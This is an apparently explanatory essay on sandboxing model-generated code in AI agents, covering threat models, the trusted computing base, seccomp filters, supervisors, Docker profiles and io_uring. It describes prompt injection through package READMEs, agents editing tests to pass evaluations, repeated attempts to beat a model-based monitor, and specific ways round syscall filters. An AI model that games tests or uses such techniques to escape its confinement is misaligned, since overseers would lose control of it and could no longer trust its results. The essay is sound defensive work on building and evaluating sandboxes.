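# Sandboxing untrusted model-generated code: syscall filters, process sandboxes, WebAssembly and the trusted computing base

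## Untrusted code, isolation boundaries and the trusted computing base

Sandboxing means running a program under enforced limits, so that it can reach only the files, memory, network connections and devices that a policy allows. Web browsers sandbox the scripts on a page, and cloud companies sandbox the programs of customers who share a machine. Sandboxing is now also used for AI agents, which are systems in which a language model calls tools in a loop to carry out a user's task. One of the most useful tools is a shell, through which the model can run any command and any program it writes. In *Sandlock*, which describes a Linux sandbox for agents, Wang and Zheng (2026) observe that coding assistants now routinely execute code that no human has reviewed.

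Engineers can confine such code in several ways. A syscall filter is a set of rules that the operating system checks before it carries out a program's request. A user-space kernel is an ordinary process that handles those requests in place of the operating system. A microVM runs the code in its own small virtual computer, and a WebAssembly runtime compiles the code into a form that cannot access memory outside its own region. Each of these works only if certain other hardware and software works too. Security engineers call this the trusted computing base, or the base for short. Comparing sandboxes largely means finding out what is in the base and what evidence there is that it works.

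### One task and four sources of harm

A developer asks an agent to add a monthly report to a small Python project and gives it a file of customer records. The agent installs a package from a public registry, runs the project's test suite, and then executes a Python snippet it has just written to total the records. The laptop also holds an SSH key, a secret file that lets anyone who has it log in to the company's servers, though the task doesn't require it. Package installs, test runs and generated Python snippets are ordinary steps in agent work, and according to Wang and Zheng, they can follow one another dozens of times a minute, too fast for anyone to read each command before it runs.

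The simplest way for the task to go wrong is a model error. For example, the snippet might try to delete old reports before writing a new one, but use the wrong path and delete the developer's home directory. *LACUNA* (2026), a design for checking generated code before it runs, treats model error as its main threat, on the grounds that even an honest and well-meaning model is an unreliable programmer.

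With an injected instruction, somebody intends the harm. For example, a package's README file might contain a sentence addressed to AI assistants, which the model reads with the rest of the page and treats as part of its instructions. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a coding assistant that sets up a project from the web and ends up running an attacker's program. The survey advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

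A malicious dependency can do harm even when the model makes no mistake. Many package managers let a package run its own script during installation, so a hostile package can act with the developer's permissions before any test runs.

The model itself may also pursue a goal its user did not set, such as passing the tests instead of writing working code. The agent may then edit the tests or look for a way around whatever blocks it. *BenchShield* (2026), a system for protecting the scores of agents under evaluation, treats the agent as an adversary that can issue any command, edit files, adapt to feedback, and exploit mistakes in the task code or the benchmark's machinery.

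A threat model specifies who the adversary is, what the adversary can do, and which dangers the design does not address. Wang and Zheng assume that the sandboxed process may run attacker-influenced code, but they exclude vulnerabilities in the operating system's kernel, side channels (leaks through timing or shared hardware) and deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's resources. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) treats the model, any instructions injected into it and the code it produces as untrusted, but excludes escape from the container or microVM, a compromised host and the trustworthiness of the model's vendor. Either design may be useful to a developer who fears a hostile package, but neither threat model covers a package that attacks the kernel.

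Attacks are also more persistent than accidents. A wrong path does its damage once, while an adversary who fails can try something else. Wang and Zheng's sandbox, for example, adds up the memory that a process requests through certain calls and kills the process when the total passes a cap. They consider this adequate for buggy code that requests too much by accident, but they recommend the kernel's own resource controls for code that sets out to exhaust the kernel's memory by unusual routes.

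### Processes, kernels and boundaries

A process is a program in execution, with its own region of memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, divides the processor, memory and devices among processes. The host kernel is the kernel of the machine that needs protection. The snippet can add numbers without the kernel, but to open a file or connect to a network it must make a system call (syscall), a request that the kernel carries out or refuses. By default, the outcome depends on which user started the process. The developer started the agent, which started the snippet, so the snippet can open any file the developer can, including the SSH key.

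A sandbox narrows those permissions. It combines an isolation mechanism with the policy that the mechanism enforces on the code inside. In a container, the kernel gives a group of processes its own view of the file system, the network and other processes, so the snippet cannot name a file outside that view. Processes in a container still make their system calls to the host kernel. A virtual machine puts the boundary at a lower level. Software and the processor together imitate a whole computer with its own kernel, and the snippet's system calls go to that guest kernel. The host handles only what the guest cannot do alone, such as sending data through a virtual network card. An escape occurs when sandboxed code causes an effect outside the sandbox that the policy forbids.

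The word "sandbox" can cause confusion because, as Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) point out in *AI Sandboxes*, AI researchers also use it for simulators, digital twins and supervised trials used to gather evidence about a system's behaviour. A simulated office where an agent cannot send real email is a sandbox in this sense, but it gives no assurance that the process running the agent's code is isolated.

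### The confinement problem

Access controls can keep the snippet away from the SSH key, but keeping it from passing on the customer records is harder, because it needs the records to do its job. Lampson (1973) separated the two problems in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He imagined a customer running a service program that belongs to someone else. He thought designers already knew well enough how to stop the service from reading data the customer had not offered, but the service could still do its work badly or leak the customer's input to its owner. Wrong results would be evidence of bad work, whereas a leak usually leaves no evidence. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the "confinement problem". Saltzer and Schroeder adopted the term in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial that became a standard reference, for letting a borrowed program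 use data while ensuring that it cannot release them.

Lampson sorted possible leaks by the kind of channel they use, and his categories fit the snippet closely. A storage channel is anything the snippet can write and an unconfined program can read, such as a temporary file that a backup tool later copies to the cloud. A legitimate channel carries information as part of its normal function. Lampson's example was the bill for the service, and the snippet's equivalent is the text it prints for the agent. A covert channel is one that nobody intended for communication. For instance, the snippet could alternate between heavy computing and idling, and another process could detect the pattern from changes in the machine's speed. Such a channel may be very slow, but Lampson noted that suitable encoding makes it reliable as long as the effect on the machine is not zero.

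Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would solve the problem completely, but Lampson rejected this rule as impractical because it also forbids system calls. He instead allowed a confined program to call another program if that program is also confined or is trusted. The kernel, which he called the "supervisor", cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it. To close the legitimate and covert channels, the caller must determine everything that goes into them, and the kernel must enforce the caller's choice, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk traffic. Since this may be inefficient, Lampson suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels when the customer can accept some leakage. Wang and Zheng relax the requirement further by putting side channels out of scope. This weakens the claim from "cannot leak" to something closer to "cannot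 leak through files or the network", which may be enough for a developer's laptop.

### Three demands on a reference monitor

Lampson's customer still depends on a component that has to be trustworthy. A year earlier, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel working for the US Air Force, had described such a component, called a reference monitor. It checks every reference by any program to any program, data or device against a list of the references that the program's user may make. The panel set three requirements for such a mechanism.

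1. It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the checker, the checks are worth nothing.
2. The system must always invoke it. If some programs run without the check, they become part of the security machinery and have to meet the other demands themselves.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

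Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system running on a Honeywell computer. A hardware register acted as a kind of reference monitor by keeping each user's program within its own memory. For input and output, however, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the register's check suspended, so the monitor was not always invoked. Even if the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. It also failed the requirement to resist tampering, since a number of penetration exercises had already succeeded. Containers have the same problem today, because the host kernel that acts as their monitor is many times larger than GCOS III.

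Testing cannot make up for the size of a trusted computing base. Anderson argued that a team of expert attackers can reveal flaws but cannot show that none remain. If the team fails to break in, the security of the system is still unknown. Saltzer and Schroeder explained why under "economy of mechanism", the first of their eight design principles, which tells designers to keep a protection mechanism as simple and small as possible. A mistake that opens an unwanted path to data goes unnoticed in normal use, because normal users do not try improper paths. In the example task, a bug in the reporting code produces a wrong total, but a bug in the sandbox may go unnoticed until a package tries the forbidden path. Somebody therefore has to inspect the software line by line, which is feasible only for a small design. The principle is still taught, and *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017), a set of slides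 for a university course on computer security, reproduces the page on which it appears.

### The base, and the claim it supports

Many useful systems don't meet the smallness requirement, and the US government wanted criteria that would cover them too. *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (Department of Defense, 1985), known as the Orange Book, therefore used a broader term than reference monitor, the trusted computing base. It defined this as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware, firmware and software, whose combination enforces a security policy. The base may be a small security kernel, a filter in front of a larger system, or an entire operating system. Its ability to enforce the policy correctly depends only on the mechanisms inside it and the correctness of the parameters that administrators enter.

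The standard also requires that protection not depend on anything outside the base. A component therefore belongs to the base if its worst possible failure could make a security claim false, whether or not its designers thought of it as a protection mechanism. A printer driver has no security function, but one that runs inside the kernel belongs to the base because it can typically reach all of the machine's memory.

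Definitions differ on whether configuration is part of the trusted computing base. The Department of Defense names the parameters administrators enter as a condition separate from the mechanisms, while Lampson (2005), in *Security in Distributed Systems*, includes configuration in the base alongside hardware and software. Security depends on configuration in both accounts, but there is good reason to treat it separately from code, because an audit or proof of the code gives no assurance about an operator's settings, such as a list of shared folders.

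A machine has no single trusted computing base, because the test for what belongs in the base starts from a claim. Lampson's slides give the example of a company network whose policy allows only outgoing web access, where the base includes the firewall. In the example task, the developer might claim that the snippet cannot read their SSH key and that it cannot leak the file they gave it. If the snippet runs in a container that includes the project folder but not the home directory, and a network filter allows connections to the package registry and little else, the two claims have different bases.

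| Component | "Cannot read my SSH key" | "Cannot leak the file I gave it" |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, memory and firmware | In the base | In the base |
| Host kernel | In the base | In the base |
| Software that sets up the container | In the base | In the base |
| Agent runtime, which starts the sandbox and chooses its policy | In the base | In the base |
| Network filter | Outside, if no reachable server holds a copy of the key | In the base |
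| Servers that the filter allows | Outside, on the same condition | In the base |
| Later steps that read files the snippet wrote | Outside, if they too run without the key | In the base, if they can reach the network |
| The model and the company that serves it | Outside, if the model cannot change the policy | In the base, if the snippet's output goes to the model |
| Python interpreter and installed package, inside the sandbox | Outside | Outside |

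The container's restricted view of the file system is the main protection for the key, but it does almost nothing to protect the records, which the snippet already holds. Protecting the records requires controlling every way they could leave. The filter is necessary but not sufficient because, as Wang and Zheng warn, an address that the policy allows for a good reason may also serve endpoints that an attacker controls. The records can also leave through the snippet's printed output, which enters the model's context. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, any records in that output leave the laptop by an approved route. The Terok design gives the model provider its own scope for a similar reason. Users have to trust the provider to some extent, but the provider should not become part of the local environment.

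Wang and Zheng address this by splitting a task into stages with different permissions. For instance, a stage that can read private data has no network access, and it passes the data through an explicit connection to another stage that can call an outside service. In the example, the snippet would run with the network off, and only a checked total would pass to the stage that calls the model. The trusted computing base for the leak claim then shrinks to roughly the base for the key, plus the code that checks the total.

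### Trusted, trustworthy and exposed

In security, a "trusted" component is one that the system depends on, whether or not it deserves that trust. Lampson called a program trusted if the customer believes that it will not leak data, and remarked that a trustworthy one is hard to write because some leaks are subtle. *BenchShield* trusts the operating system and the container runtime to enforce the controls that they report. Stating this dependence shows where the design would break, but evidence that it will hold has to come from inspection, testing, proof or a record of use.

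Singh and colleagues propose a weakest-link rule for evidence from AI test environments, under which a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. The rule applies to a trusted computing base with little change. If a carefully audited container runtime runs on a neglected kernel, the SSH-key claim is only as strong as the evidence that the kernel is secure.

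The base also differs from the attack surface, which is the set of points where an adversary can supply input. The Python interpreter in the example has a large attack surface because hostile code runs directly on it, but it is outside the base because the sandbox should hold even if the interpreter is compromised. The compiler that built the host kernel is in the base, but the snippet cannot send it input because it ran months earlier on another machine. The most urgent components are those that the snippet can reach and on which the claim depends, such as the kernel's code for opening files.

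### Counting a base

A trusted computing base is usually measured by its total lines of code, which indicates how much someone would have to read or prove to establish the claim in full. This count is easy to misreport. Wang and Zheng's sandbox is about 7,000 lines of Rust, but they also list the host kernel and the agent runtime as trusted, so 7,000 lines is only what the sandbox adds to the base.

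A count of reachable code includes only the lines that sandboxed code can cause to run. A kernel contains drivers for devices that the laptop does not have and support for disabled protocols. Those lines add to the kernel's total, but the snippet cannot exploit a flaw in a driver that never loads. A syscall filter can greatly reduce the reachable code without removing any code from the kernel. The count depends on configuration, and it is hard to establish exactly because one permitted system call may lead into many parts of the kernel.

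Another measure is the width of the interface, meaning how many kinds of request can cross the boundary and how complicated each may be. In *Why I Stopped Caring About the TCB*, Ghosn and Kogias argue that this is the measure that matters and that attention to code size is a "wild goose chase". Their subject is confidential computing, in which special hardware protects a program from the machine that hosts it, so the trusted code is inside the boundary and the untrusted code is outside, the reverse of an agent sandbox. They observe that any attack on such a program must come through an interaction with untrusted code, and they cite a family of attacks that worked against both full virtual machines and systems designed to have a small trusted computing base. They reason that a mathematics library that cannot access the network or the disk poses no risk, however large it is.

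The argument is less persuasive about the boundaries themselves than about the code they surround. One of the two designs that Ghosn and Kogias propose relies on a trusted intermediary for all communication, and they concede that its security still depends on the correctness of a single small, privileged piece of code. The size of that code therefore still matters. A narrow interface can also have complex code behind it, since a single system call may accept hundreds of device-specific commands. The counts measure different things, so a fair comparison of sandboxes has to report more than one of them.

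Any of these counts is incomplete if it covers only the sandbox's source code. The machine runs the output of a compiler and a linker, and an error or a hidden change in those tools can add behaviour that reviewers of the source code would not see. Anderson therefore asked for compilers and linkers that are certifiably free of hidden entry points, or else for an independent check of their output. Ghosn and Kogias likewise include the tools that compile code and prepare system images in the trusted computing base.

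Hardware belongs in the trusted computing base because the processor, on the kernel's instructions, enforces the separation between one process's memory and another's. If the processor fails to do so, no software running on it can guarantee that separation. Anderson's panel assumed that hardware works properly, and reported that hardware faults had caused few security problems in practice. Modern designs often keep this assumption. Wang and Zheng, for example, exclude side channels, so they are in effect trusting the processor not to reveal through timing what it protects from direct reading.

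### Is the model part of the base?

Published threat models for agents differ on whether the model belongs in the trusted computing base. Dehghantanha and Homayoun define the base as the components whose compromise undermines the security of the system. Their list begins with the model's weights and the system prompt, followed by the sandboxes and validators for tools, the store of secrets, and the pipeline that indexes an organisation's private documents. Yet in the same section they call the model an untrusted code generator whose output a system must validate before execution. *LACUNA* excludes the model from the base. It trusts the compiler, the runtime that executes checked code and the program that calls the agent, and it assumes that the model may misbehave arbitrarily.

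Most of the disagreement goes away under the worst-case test, which assumes that an attacker has replaced the weights. If the sandbox works, the snippet still cannot read the SSH key, because a sandbox for hostile code makes no assumption about who wrote the code. But the monthly report may be wrong, and an agent with permission to send email may send customer records to a stranger. The weights are therefore part of the trusted computing base for claims about how an agent uses its permissions, but not for claims that it cannot exceed them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's phrase "system security" covers both sorts of claim, which would explain why they treat the model as both trusted and untrusted within a few lines.

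For containment, the model should also be kept out of the trusted computing base because a reference monitor must be tamper-proof, and a stranger can influence the model by writing a README file that it reads. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves assume that prompts can manipulate the model and that its built-in safeguards are insufficient.

If a model reads each command and decides whether it may run, the model is the reference monitor, and it is part of the trusted computing base for every claim that depends on its decisions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) finds that the classical guarantees do not apply in this case. Kernels and memory protection behave predictably, but a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Nobody can prove that a model will always enforce a policy. An attacker can also search systematically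 for inputs that look harmless but produce the wrong decision.

Their example is a monitor that correctly refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time, which would be a good rate for a spam filter. But if each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is about 63% after 100 attempts and passes 99% after 459. An agent that runs thirty commands a minute could make 100 attempts in under four minutes. If anything, assuming independence favors the monitor, because an attacker who has found one request that works can repeat it.

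There is still a serious reason to want a model's judgement, because the right policy can depend on what the user has just asked for. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to comment on one numbered issue in a software project. The policy should let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing more. No developer could have written that policy in advance, and the user's next request may call for a different one. Wang and Zheng similarly observe that a package install needs network access that the test run after it should not keep. Christodorescu and colleagues regard predicting such policies securely as an open research problem. They recommend that designers check a model's decisions against deterministic information from outside the model, and they suspect that provable defences on top of a probabilistic base may be impossible.

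If the model can only remove permissions from a set that the kernel enforces, a wrong decision may make a step fail, but the outer limit holds. If it can add permissions, every security claim that the addition affects depends on the model. In the example task, the home directory can stay outside the container whatever the model decides, while the model decides whether each install may contact the registry. The safety of the SSH key then depends on the kernel, the container software and the hardware. If the customer records are in the project folder during an install, their safety also depends on the model's most recent decision.

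## Syscall filtering: what a filter can and cannot decide

Linux filters system calls with seccomp, short for "secure computing". The kernel runs the filter at every system call, so the filter is hard to evade, but it receives only a few facts about each call. Many policies a developer wants, such as keeping the Python snippet away from the SSH key, depend on facts the filter does not receive.

### Strict mode

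Andrea Arcangeli added seccomp to Linux in 2005, according to rahalkar.dev's *Seccomp-BPF* (2026). The original version, now called strict mode, has no settings. Once a thread (one line of execution within a process) turns it on, the thread can only read and write files that are already open, return from a signal handler, and exit. If it makes any other system call, the kernel kills it. The Linux manual page *seccomp(2)* suggests this mode for number-crunching programs that have to run untrusted byte code.

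In *Sandboxing*, Kelly and Fuh (2025) used strict mode to confine zlib, a widely used compression library. A trusted parent process sends data through a pipe to a child process, which enters strict mode, runs the library and sends back the result. They reason that the kernel probably implements strict mode correctly because its rule is so simple. However, ordinary programs make system calls that their programmers never wrote, and strict mode forbids calls used to load shared libraries, randomize memory layout and allocate memory. Kelly and Fuh therefore had to build zlib into the program beforehand and supply their own small memory allocator.

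Even in strict mode, the child can return false results or waste processor time. On many machines it can also read the clock, because Linux provides the time without a system call. Seccomp also does not restrict code that runs before the filter is installed. Kelly and Fuh show that a malicious library can exploit this, so they limit their claims to benign libraries that an attacker takes over with crafted input. In an agent sandbox, a trusted program has to install the filter before it loads anything that the model wrote or downloaded.

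### Filter mode

Linux 3.5 (2012) added a filter mode in which a process supplies its own rules as a small program. The rules are written in Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), a language created in the early 1990s to select network packets. A BPF program can load a number, do simple arithmetic, compare the result with a constant, jump forward and return a value. It cannot jump backward, so every filter finishes. The kernel rejects filters longer than 4,096 instructions.

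When a process makes a system call, the kernel runs the filter on a 64-byte record with four parts:

- the number of the system call (4 bytes)
- the processor architecture whose calling convention the program used (4 bytes)
- the instruction pointer, which is the address of the machine instruction that made the call (8 bytes)
- six arguments (8 bytes each), though many calls use fewer

The filter returns one of eight verdicts, listed here from highest to lowest precedence.

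| Verdict | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| Kill process | Ends the whole process without carrying out the call |
| Kill thread | Ends only the thread that made the call |
| Trap | Skips the call and sends the thread a signal |
| Error | Skips the call and returns an error number that the filter specifies |
| Notify | Suspends the call and passes it to a supervisor process |
| Trace | Consults an attached tracing program, such as a debugger, before it acts |
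| Log | Records the call and carries it out |
| Allow | Carries out the call |

A process can install several filters. The kernel runs all of them and applies the result with the highest precedence, so a new filter cannot loosen an old one. Child processes inherit the filters, and a process keeps its filters when it switches to a different program.

To install a filter, an unprivileged process must first permanently give up the ability to gain privileges by starting a privileged program. *seccomp(2)* explains that, without this rule, an attacker could start a privileged program under a filter that falsely reports success when the program tries to drop its privileges. The program would then keep running with those privileges.

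### A ten-instruction filter

Suppose the code that totals the customer records only needs to read one file and write another. A trusted launcher opens both files, installs the following filter, and passes control to the code in the same process. The call numbers are for 64-bit x86 Linux.

```
0  load the architecture
1  if it is not 64-bit x86, go to 9
2  load the call number
3  if it is 0 (read), go to 7
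4  if it is 1 (write), go to 7
5  if it is 231 (exit), go to 7
6  if it is 41 (new socket), go to 8; otherwise go to 9
7  return "allow"
8  return "error: permission denied"
9  return "kill process"
```

When a process opens a file, the kernel gives it a small number, called a file descriptor, that identifies the file in later calls. To write the total, the code makes call 1 with three arguments: the descriptor, the data's memory address and its length. Instruction 4 matches, and the kernel carries out the write. If the code asks for a network socket, instruction 6 matches, the code gets an error, and the part of the kernel that creates sockets never runs. If the code tries to open a third file, no instruction matches, and the kernel kills the process.

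The first two instructions are necessary because an x86 machine can accept system calls under more than one numbering scheme. Number 41 creates a socket in the 64-bit scheme but duplicates a file descriptor in the 32-bit scheme. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes filtering by number without checking the architecture as the biggest pitfall in using seccomp.

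This filter prevents the code from opening new sockets, but if the launcher has left a network connection open, the code can send the customer records over it with the same write call that it uses for files. The 64-byte record that the filter receives contains the descriptor's number, but not whether it refers to a file or a connection. The launcher must therefore close every other descriptor before the code starts.

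A filter can also test arguments that are plain numbers. It could allow writes only to descriptor 4, or allow a program to open files for reading but not for writing. But some calls ignore the upper half of a 64-bit argument, while the filter receives all of it, so the kernel can treat two values as the same when the filter treats them as different.

### Why a filter cannot choose between paths

A real Python program opens files as it runs, so its filter has to allow the call that opens them. The developer wants to add a condition that permits the records file and forbids the SSH key. A path is text that may be too long to fit in an argument, so the program stores it in its own memory and passes a pointer, the address where the text begins.

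The filter receives the address but cannot read the path stored there. The program can put either path at the same address, so a request for the records and a request for the key can have identical arguments, and no rule based on those arguments can distinguish them.

Linux's developers could have let filters follow pointers, but this would have created a worse problem. Garfinkel (2003), in *Traps and Pitfalls*, describes it from experience with Janus, a sandbox in which an ordinary process approved or refused another program's system calls. The kernel copies numerical arguments as soon as a call begins, so the program cannot change them afterwards. It leaves text in the program's memory until just before it uses it. If a monitor inspects the text in the meantime, the following can happen:

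1. One thread of the program asks to open a file.
2. The monitor reads the path, sees the name of the records file and approves the call.
3. A second thread replaces the path in memory with that of the SSH key.
4. The kernel reads the path and opens the key.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The monitor applied the right rule, but to text that the kernel never used. According to the Linux kernel documentation, seccomp users are not vulnerable to this race because BPF programs cannot follow pointers.

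### Garfinkel's other pitfalls

Garfinkel lists five kinds of mistake, including races and duplicating the work of the operating system. Janus needed the network protocol of each socket, and at first it kept its own record. The programmers had overlooked one of the calls that change what a descriptor refers to, so the record could be wrong. They had long experience with Unix, and several other people had looked over the code, but nobody noticed the mistake until a rewrite several years later. The corrected version got the protocol from the kernel.

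A monitor can also guard the obvious route to a resource but miss an indirect one. A process that may not open a file can sometimes receive an open descriptor from another process, or get a system service to read the file for it. This is a practical concern for agents because a developer's laptop runs many services that might carry out such requests.

Restricting a program to some of the available system calls is difficult when the calls interact. For example, a symbolic link is a file-system entry that points to another file, and a program can use one to make an approved path lead somewhere else. Garfinkel examines three attempts to make these links safe. The first rule restricted which links a program could create, the second also stopped it from renaming them, and the third refused access through links altogether. Each rule left a gap, and Garfinkel concludes that withholding calls alone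 does not seem to provide a general solution.

The last kind of mistake is to overlook the effects of refusing a call. Many programs that start with full privileges don't check whether they succeeded in dropping them. If a sandbox refuses that call, the program may continue with more power than it should have, so a stricter policy can make it more dangerous. Garfinkel generally advises allowing such calls or else stopping the program. In seccomp, killing the process can therefore be safer than returning an error.

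To prevent the race over arguments, Janus copied them into kernel memory before the monitor checked them, and the kernel then used the same copy. The code for this made up about a quarter of a kernel module of fewer than 2,000 lines. It also added a risk, because the module let system calls take arguments from kernel memory, and a mistake there might have given the untrusted program access to that memory.

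Some newer tools intercept system calls by rewriting a program's machine code. *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier tools of this kind could not reliably intercept every call. A tool that misses calls fails Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the reference monitor. Seccomp has an advantage because the kernel checks each call on entry, whatever instruction produced it.

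### Asking a supervisor

A filter that cannot decide about a path can pass the question to a program that can read it. Since Linux 5.0, the "notify" verdict has allowed this. The program that answers is the supervisor, a trusted process outside the sandbox. The manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* sets out the procedure, which in outline is as follows:

1. The sandboxed process installs a filter and gives the supervisor a descriptor on which notifications will arrive.
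2. When a call matches, the kernel suspends the thread that made it. The supervisor receives the 64-byte record, the thread's ID and a unique number for the request.
3. The supervisor can now read the path from the sandboxed process's memory. After reading, it must ask the kernel whether the request is still pending. The thread may have died and its ID passed to another process, or a signal may have interrupted the call.
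4. The supervisor sends an answer, and the thread resumes.

The answer can be a result, an error or, since Linux 5.5, an instruction to continue with the original call. Continuing brings back the race, because the kernel then rereads the path from the sandboxed process's memory. *seccomp_unotify(2)* therefore warns strongly against using the mechanism for security policy.

In the sound version, the supervisor never returns "continue". It copies the path into its own memory once, checks the copy and uses it to open the file itself. Since Linux 5.9, it can then place the open descriptor in the sandboxed process, which receives the descriptor's number as if its call had succeeded. The kernel never reads the path from the sandboxed process, so changing it there after the copy is made has no effect.

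This is consistent with the manual's warning, which is mainly about the race that "continue" causes. The manual also warns that a sandboxed process with permission to add filters can install one whose verdict takes precedence over "notify", so that the supervisor never learns of the call. Every such verdict refuses the call, so the process can hide a request but cannot get the kernel to carry it out. Wang and Zheng use the sound version for network connections. Their supervisor duplicates the process's socket, copies the destination address once, checks the copy and connects to the address in it. Their sandbox refuses any operation that it cannot decide on without a race.

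Even if the supervisor copies the path, another process can redirect a symbolic link after the supervisor has approved the path and before it opens the file. Resolving the links before the check does not help, as Garfinkel points out, because they can change afterwards. One remedy is for the supervisor to open the file first, check with the kernel which file it has opened, and hand over the descriptor only if the policy allows it. Wang and Zheng leave path rules to Landlock, a Linux feature that enforces them in the kernel.

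A supervisor adds code to the trusted computing base. It usually has more privileges than the sandboxed code, and it processes data that hostile code may have written. If it crashes, it fails safely, because the kernel then returns an error for every call that would have gone to it.

### Denylists, allowlists and Docker's default

A syscall filter can block only the listed calls (a denylist) or permit only the listed calls (an allowlist). *seccomp(2)* strongly recommends allowlists. A denylist goes out of date whenever the kernel gains a dangerous call or option, and a program can often bypass it by expressing a forbidden value in another form with the same meaning.

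Docker applies an allowlist of system calls to every container unless the operator chooses another profile. A call that is not on the list fails with a "permission denied" error. Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020), in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, reported that the default profile blocked 44 of the kernel's roughly 350 calls. Docker's documentation still gives a figure of around 44 and describes the profile as "moderately protective while providing wide application compatibility".

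The blocked calls include obsolete ones and some that affect things all containers share, such as the system clock and the kernel's store of keys. Many of the others, including those that mount file systems, load kernel modules or restart the machine, already require privileges that a container normally lacks. The filter is a second barrier against these calls, and it keeps hostile code from reaching even the kernel code that checks privileges.

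An allowlist of about 300 system calls protects little more than a denylist of 44 would. Its advantage is that any new Linux call stays blocked until somebody adds it to the profile.

Docker sometimes has to use a denylist within a permitted call. A program that creates a socket specifies an address family, such as the one for internet addresses or the one for the kernel's cryptographic functions. Docker blocks particular families and permits the rest. It blocked the cryptographic family in 2026, after the discovery of a kernel flaw that allowed code in a container to gain privileges. The notes for one Docker release list a further block on obsolete socket families. Containers could use each of these families for years before Docker blocked it.

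### Generating a profile

A program that needs only a few dozen system calls can have a much shorter allowlist, but somebody has to find out which calls it needs. Programmers rarely know, because they use library functions and the library makes the system calls. In the standard C library, for example, `fork` makes a call named `clone`, and `open` made the `open` call until version 2.26, which switched to `openat`. An update like this can break a filter even if the program hasn't changed.

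Software can compile the list automatically, for example by running the program and recording the calls it makes. The Linux kernel documentation suggests this as a use for the "log" verdict. The resulting list is tight, but it omits any call that the test runs did not trigger. Suppose a program makes a certain call in one run out of 500. The chance that 20 independent test runs all miss it is 0.998^20, or about 96%. An agent that runs the program 30 times a minute would need the missing call after about 17 minutes on average. *seccomp(2)* warns that testing may not reveal such failures in rarely used parts of a program.

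The other approach is to analyze the machine code of the program and its libraries to find every system call they could make. This covers rare cases better but produces a longer list, because the analysis often cannot rule out library functions that the program never uses. It can also miss a call whose number the program computes at run time. The operator has to choose between a tight profile that may break the program and a loose one that leaves more of the kernel exposed.

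Both approaches require the program to exist before the profile is created. An agent writes its snippet afterwards, so the profile has to cover whatever the Python interpreter and the installed packages might need. Recording is also unsafe when the program is untrusted, because any dangerous call a hostile package makes during the recorded run is added to its allowlist.

### One call, many operations

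Filtering by number works best when each number stands for one operation. On some architectures, including 32-bit x86, `socketcall` can perform any socket operation, and it takes the operation's arguments through a pointer. When Docker blocked the cryptographic socket family, its filter could not apply that rule to `socketcall`, so Docker denied the whole call. This caused compatibility problems for 32-bit programs, and in version 29.4.3 Docker stopped denying the call and moved the rule to AppArmor, an access-control system within the kernel. AppArmor checks the rule when the kernel creates the socket, whichever call led to it.

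A more serious case is io_uring, a Linux interface for fast input and output. The program and the kernel share queues in memory. The program places requests in one queue, for instance to open a file, create a socket or send data, and the kernel reports the results in another. A single system call can submit a batch of requests. The filter runs once for that call, and its record includes the number of requests but not their contents. If a filter permits io_uring and denies the ordinary call for new sockets, the program can still create a socket through the queue.

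Jens Axboe, who maintains io_uring, accepts this criticism. In *Per-task io_uring opcode restrictions* (2026), he writes that seccomp works well for system calls that can be judged by their number and arguments, but that tools such as Docker have little choice but to disable io_uring entirely. Docker's default profile blocks all three io_uring calls because attackers could use vulnerabilities in io_uring to break out of containers.

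A month later, in *io_uring cBPF filter support* (2026), Axboe submitted code that lets BPF filters run inside io_uring. These filters run after the kernel has copied a request's data into its own memory, so the program can no longer change what the filter examines. Janus's remedy used the same principle. According to the manual page *io_uring_register_bpf_filter(3)*, a filter can check the family, type and protocol of a new socket and whether a request opens a file for reading or writing, but it still does not receive the path. An operator can refuse every operation that has no filter, but a filter for a process does not affect queues that the process has already created. An operator who wants to permit io_uring safely now has to write two sets of rules and keep them consistent.

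### The filter's trusted computing base

The Linux kernel documentation describes system call filtering as a tool for people who build sandboxes and states that it "isn't a sandbox" itself. A person can check the ten-instruction filter above by hand in a few minutes, but whether it confines the code also depends on the launcher, the processor, the part of the kernel that runs filters, and all the kernel code behind the permitted calls.

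Even a write may run kernel code for a disk, a pipe, a terminal or a network connection, depending on what the descriptor refers to. Some kernel code also runs without any system call, for example when a program accesses a page of memory that the kernel has not yet loaded. Anjali and colleagues note that each system call is a possible route of attack, since a flaw in the kernel could let a program bypass the kernel's protections.

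The ten-instruction filter protects the SSH key directly because it stops the code from opening any file. Docker's default profile permits the call that opens files, so a Docker container relies on its restricted view of the file system to protect the key. Docker's filter helps by keeping hostile code away from some of the kernel's flaws. The same kernel enforces the filter and the restricted view, so a single serious flaw behind one of the roughly 300 permitted calls could defeat both.

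## Process sandboxes on a shared kernel

Process sandboxes combine a syscall filter with rules that the kernel applies when it opens a file. The filter alone cannot distinguish a file of customer records from an SSH key, but the kernel can, because by then it has copied the path, followed any symbolic links and found the file itself. Applying the rules at that point leaves no gap between checking the file and using it. The sandboxed program remains an ordinary process that makes its system calls to the host kernel.

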